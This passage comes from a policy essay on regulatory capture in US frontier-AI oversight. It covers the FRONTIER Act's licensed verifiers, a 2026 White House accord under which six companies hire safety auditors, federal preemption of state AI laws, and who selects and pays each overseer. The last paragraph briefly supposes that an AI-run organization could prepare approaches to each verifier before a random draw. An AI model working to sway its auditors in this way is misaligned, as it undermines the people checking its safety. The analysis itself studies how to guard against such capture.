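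Their baseline model leaves out the two dangers that matter most for capture, which are bribery and companies searching for the most lenient regulator. The model matches companies with regulators instead. It can show how to make a private regulator work hard, but not whether that regulator would stay independent of a company that could switch to another one.

A version of the idea has reached Congress in the FRONTIER Act, announced in July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill would have the Commerce Department license "independent verification organizations" to assess the largest AI developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), each of these developers would have to retain a verifier and give it access to unredacted records at any time.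 A verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains something close to a vigilant incentive. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This gives a verifier a strong reason to report problems in writing. But as in Bova and colleagues' model, the threat depends on someone else discovering the failure, which might happen only after an accident.

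### The auditors that six companies agreed to hire

While the bill waits in Congress, the main federal arrangement is a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House published the first deadlines on December 3, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

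| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to set the standards. An auditor hired before a standard is agreed may be able to influence it, but may also end up checking a company against rules the company wrote for itself. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The planned controls should keep models from accessing digital systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

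Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the accord as four layers of oversight and reports that the White House is considering making it binding. If management wanted to hide a danger, it would have some influence over every layer, because the company forms the internal team, writes the internal controls and hires the auditor, and the board committee is part of the company. The external auditor and the board committee could still resist, especially if they could go to the government without management's permission.

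The government's side of the accord is also fairly centralised. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence chairs the task force and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps to lead it. Working together could help the agencies notice when a company gives them inconsistent accounts. It also gives the companies one body to persuade, whose leaders the president can dismiss. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. If so, officials may hear about fewer of the disagreements between companies that would help them decide what to investigate.

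### State laws as a second check

State governments answer to different voters from the president, so they are the most obvious second check on federal oversight of AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states have kept passing AI rules despite Trump's warning not to. On June 12, 2026, a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI while the White House and Congress were negotiating a deal that could override some state AI laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). Like New York's regulator in the Standard Chartered case, the states could act without waiting for the federal government.

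The federal government has been trying to limit states' power to regulate AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the dispute from a December 2025 executive order, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state laws this way.

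Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, and the state changed it before any court settled the matter. In May the governor signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to give notice. The privacy group said the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have caused the change, since legislators may have had their own doubts about the original law. But the case shows that a state can come under pressure from a company and the federal government at the same time, whereas divided oversight is supposed to work by having one government resist what the other allows.

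Congress has considered several ways of dividing AI oversight between the federal government and the states. A draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill introduced in July would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect the public more than federal law does.

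| Arrangement | Who can set these duties | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| State laws only | Each state | Each state, under its own law |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Congress and the Commerce Department | The US attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in |
| Floor preemption | The federal government, plus states that want stricter rules | The same officials, plus states under their own stricter laws |

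The July bill would thus take away the states' power to write their own rules but let them help enforce the federal ones. A developer that persuaded the Commerce Department to write weak requirements would benefit nationwide. If the requirements were strong, however, it would have to deal with every participating state as well as the US attorney general to escape a fine. Under floor preemption, weak federal requirements would matter less, because any state could set stricter ones. Somebody would still have to decide which state laws are stricter, and that decision could attract lobbying.

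Extra enforcers add less protection if they all depend on the same evidence. Under the bill, state attorneys general could opt in to receive audit and incident reports, but if 20 of them read the same misleading report, they might all reach the same wrong conclusion. The bill preserves laws that apply to businesses generally, so states might still use their own powers to investigate suspected fraud, though they would need the technical staff to do so.

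Some objections to state regulation are reasonable even if no regulator is captured. Developers may have to follow dozens of different laws, and small states may lack the expertise to judge an advanced model. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reports that nearly two dozen states called for federal action in September, so not all states want to regulate AI alone. But competition in laxity is less of a danger here than in banking, because state AI laws can apply wherever a company does business. A company that moved its headquarters to a lenient state wouldn't necessarily escape California's rules.

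### Who selects and pays each overseer

The number of bodies overseeing an AI developer can be a misleading measure of their independence. Better measures are who chose each body, who pays it and what it can do by itself.

| Overseer | Who selects it | Who pays it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the 2026 accord | The company | The company | Monitor model safety, with no set penalties for what it finds |
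| Annual auditor under the FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer | Produce a report for federal and participating state officials |
| Licensed verifier under the Act | The developer, from those the Commerce Department licenses | The developer retains it, and it must disclose its funding | Refer an imminent danger to the Secretary of Commerce |
| Secretary of Commerce | The president, with the Senate's consent | Federal taxpayers | Suspend or restrict a model |
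| State attorneys general | Voters, in most states | State taxpayers | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |

Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would be the only federal official who could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that wanted to avoid such an order would have to win over only the Secretary, or the president who appointed the Secretary. Several auditors and verifiers might warn of the danger, but they couldn't stop the model. Their warnings could still make inaction embarrassing if Congress or the public heard about them.

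The bill has some protections for auditors' independence. A developer and its auditor may not hold a financial interest in each other, verifiers must show that they are independent of the industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report on their independence every year. These rules would prevent a developer from owning its verifier, but the verifier would still fear losing a customer.

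That fear could be strong because verifiers would have so few customers. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier. If six such companies were split equally among three verifiers, a verifier would lose half its customers when one company left. Even the Office of Thrift Supervision depended far less than that on Washington Mutual.

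The Commerce Department could instead assign verifiers at random and pay them from a fund that all the developers contribute to, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. With only three verifiers, though, an AI-run organization could easily prepare an approach to each before the draw. Random assignment would protect better if the department licensed more verifiers than it needed in a given year, or if a second verifier repeated some of the tests without warning.
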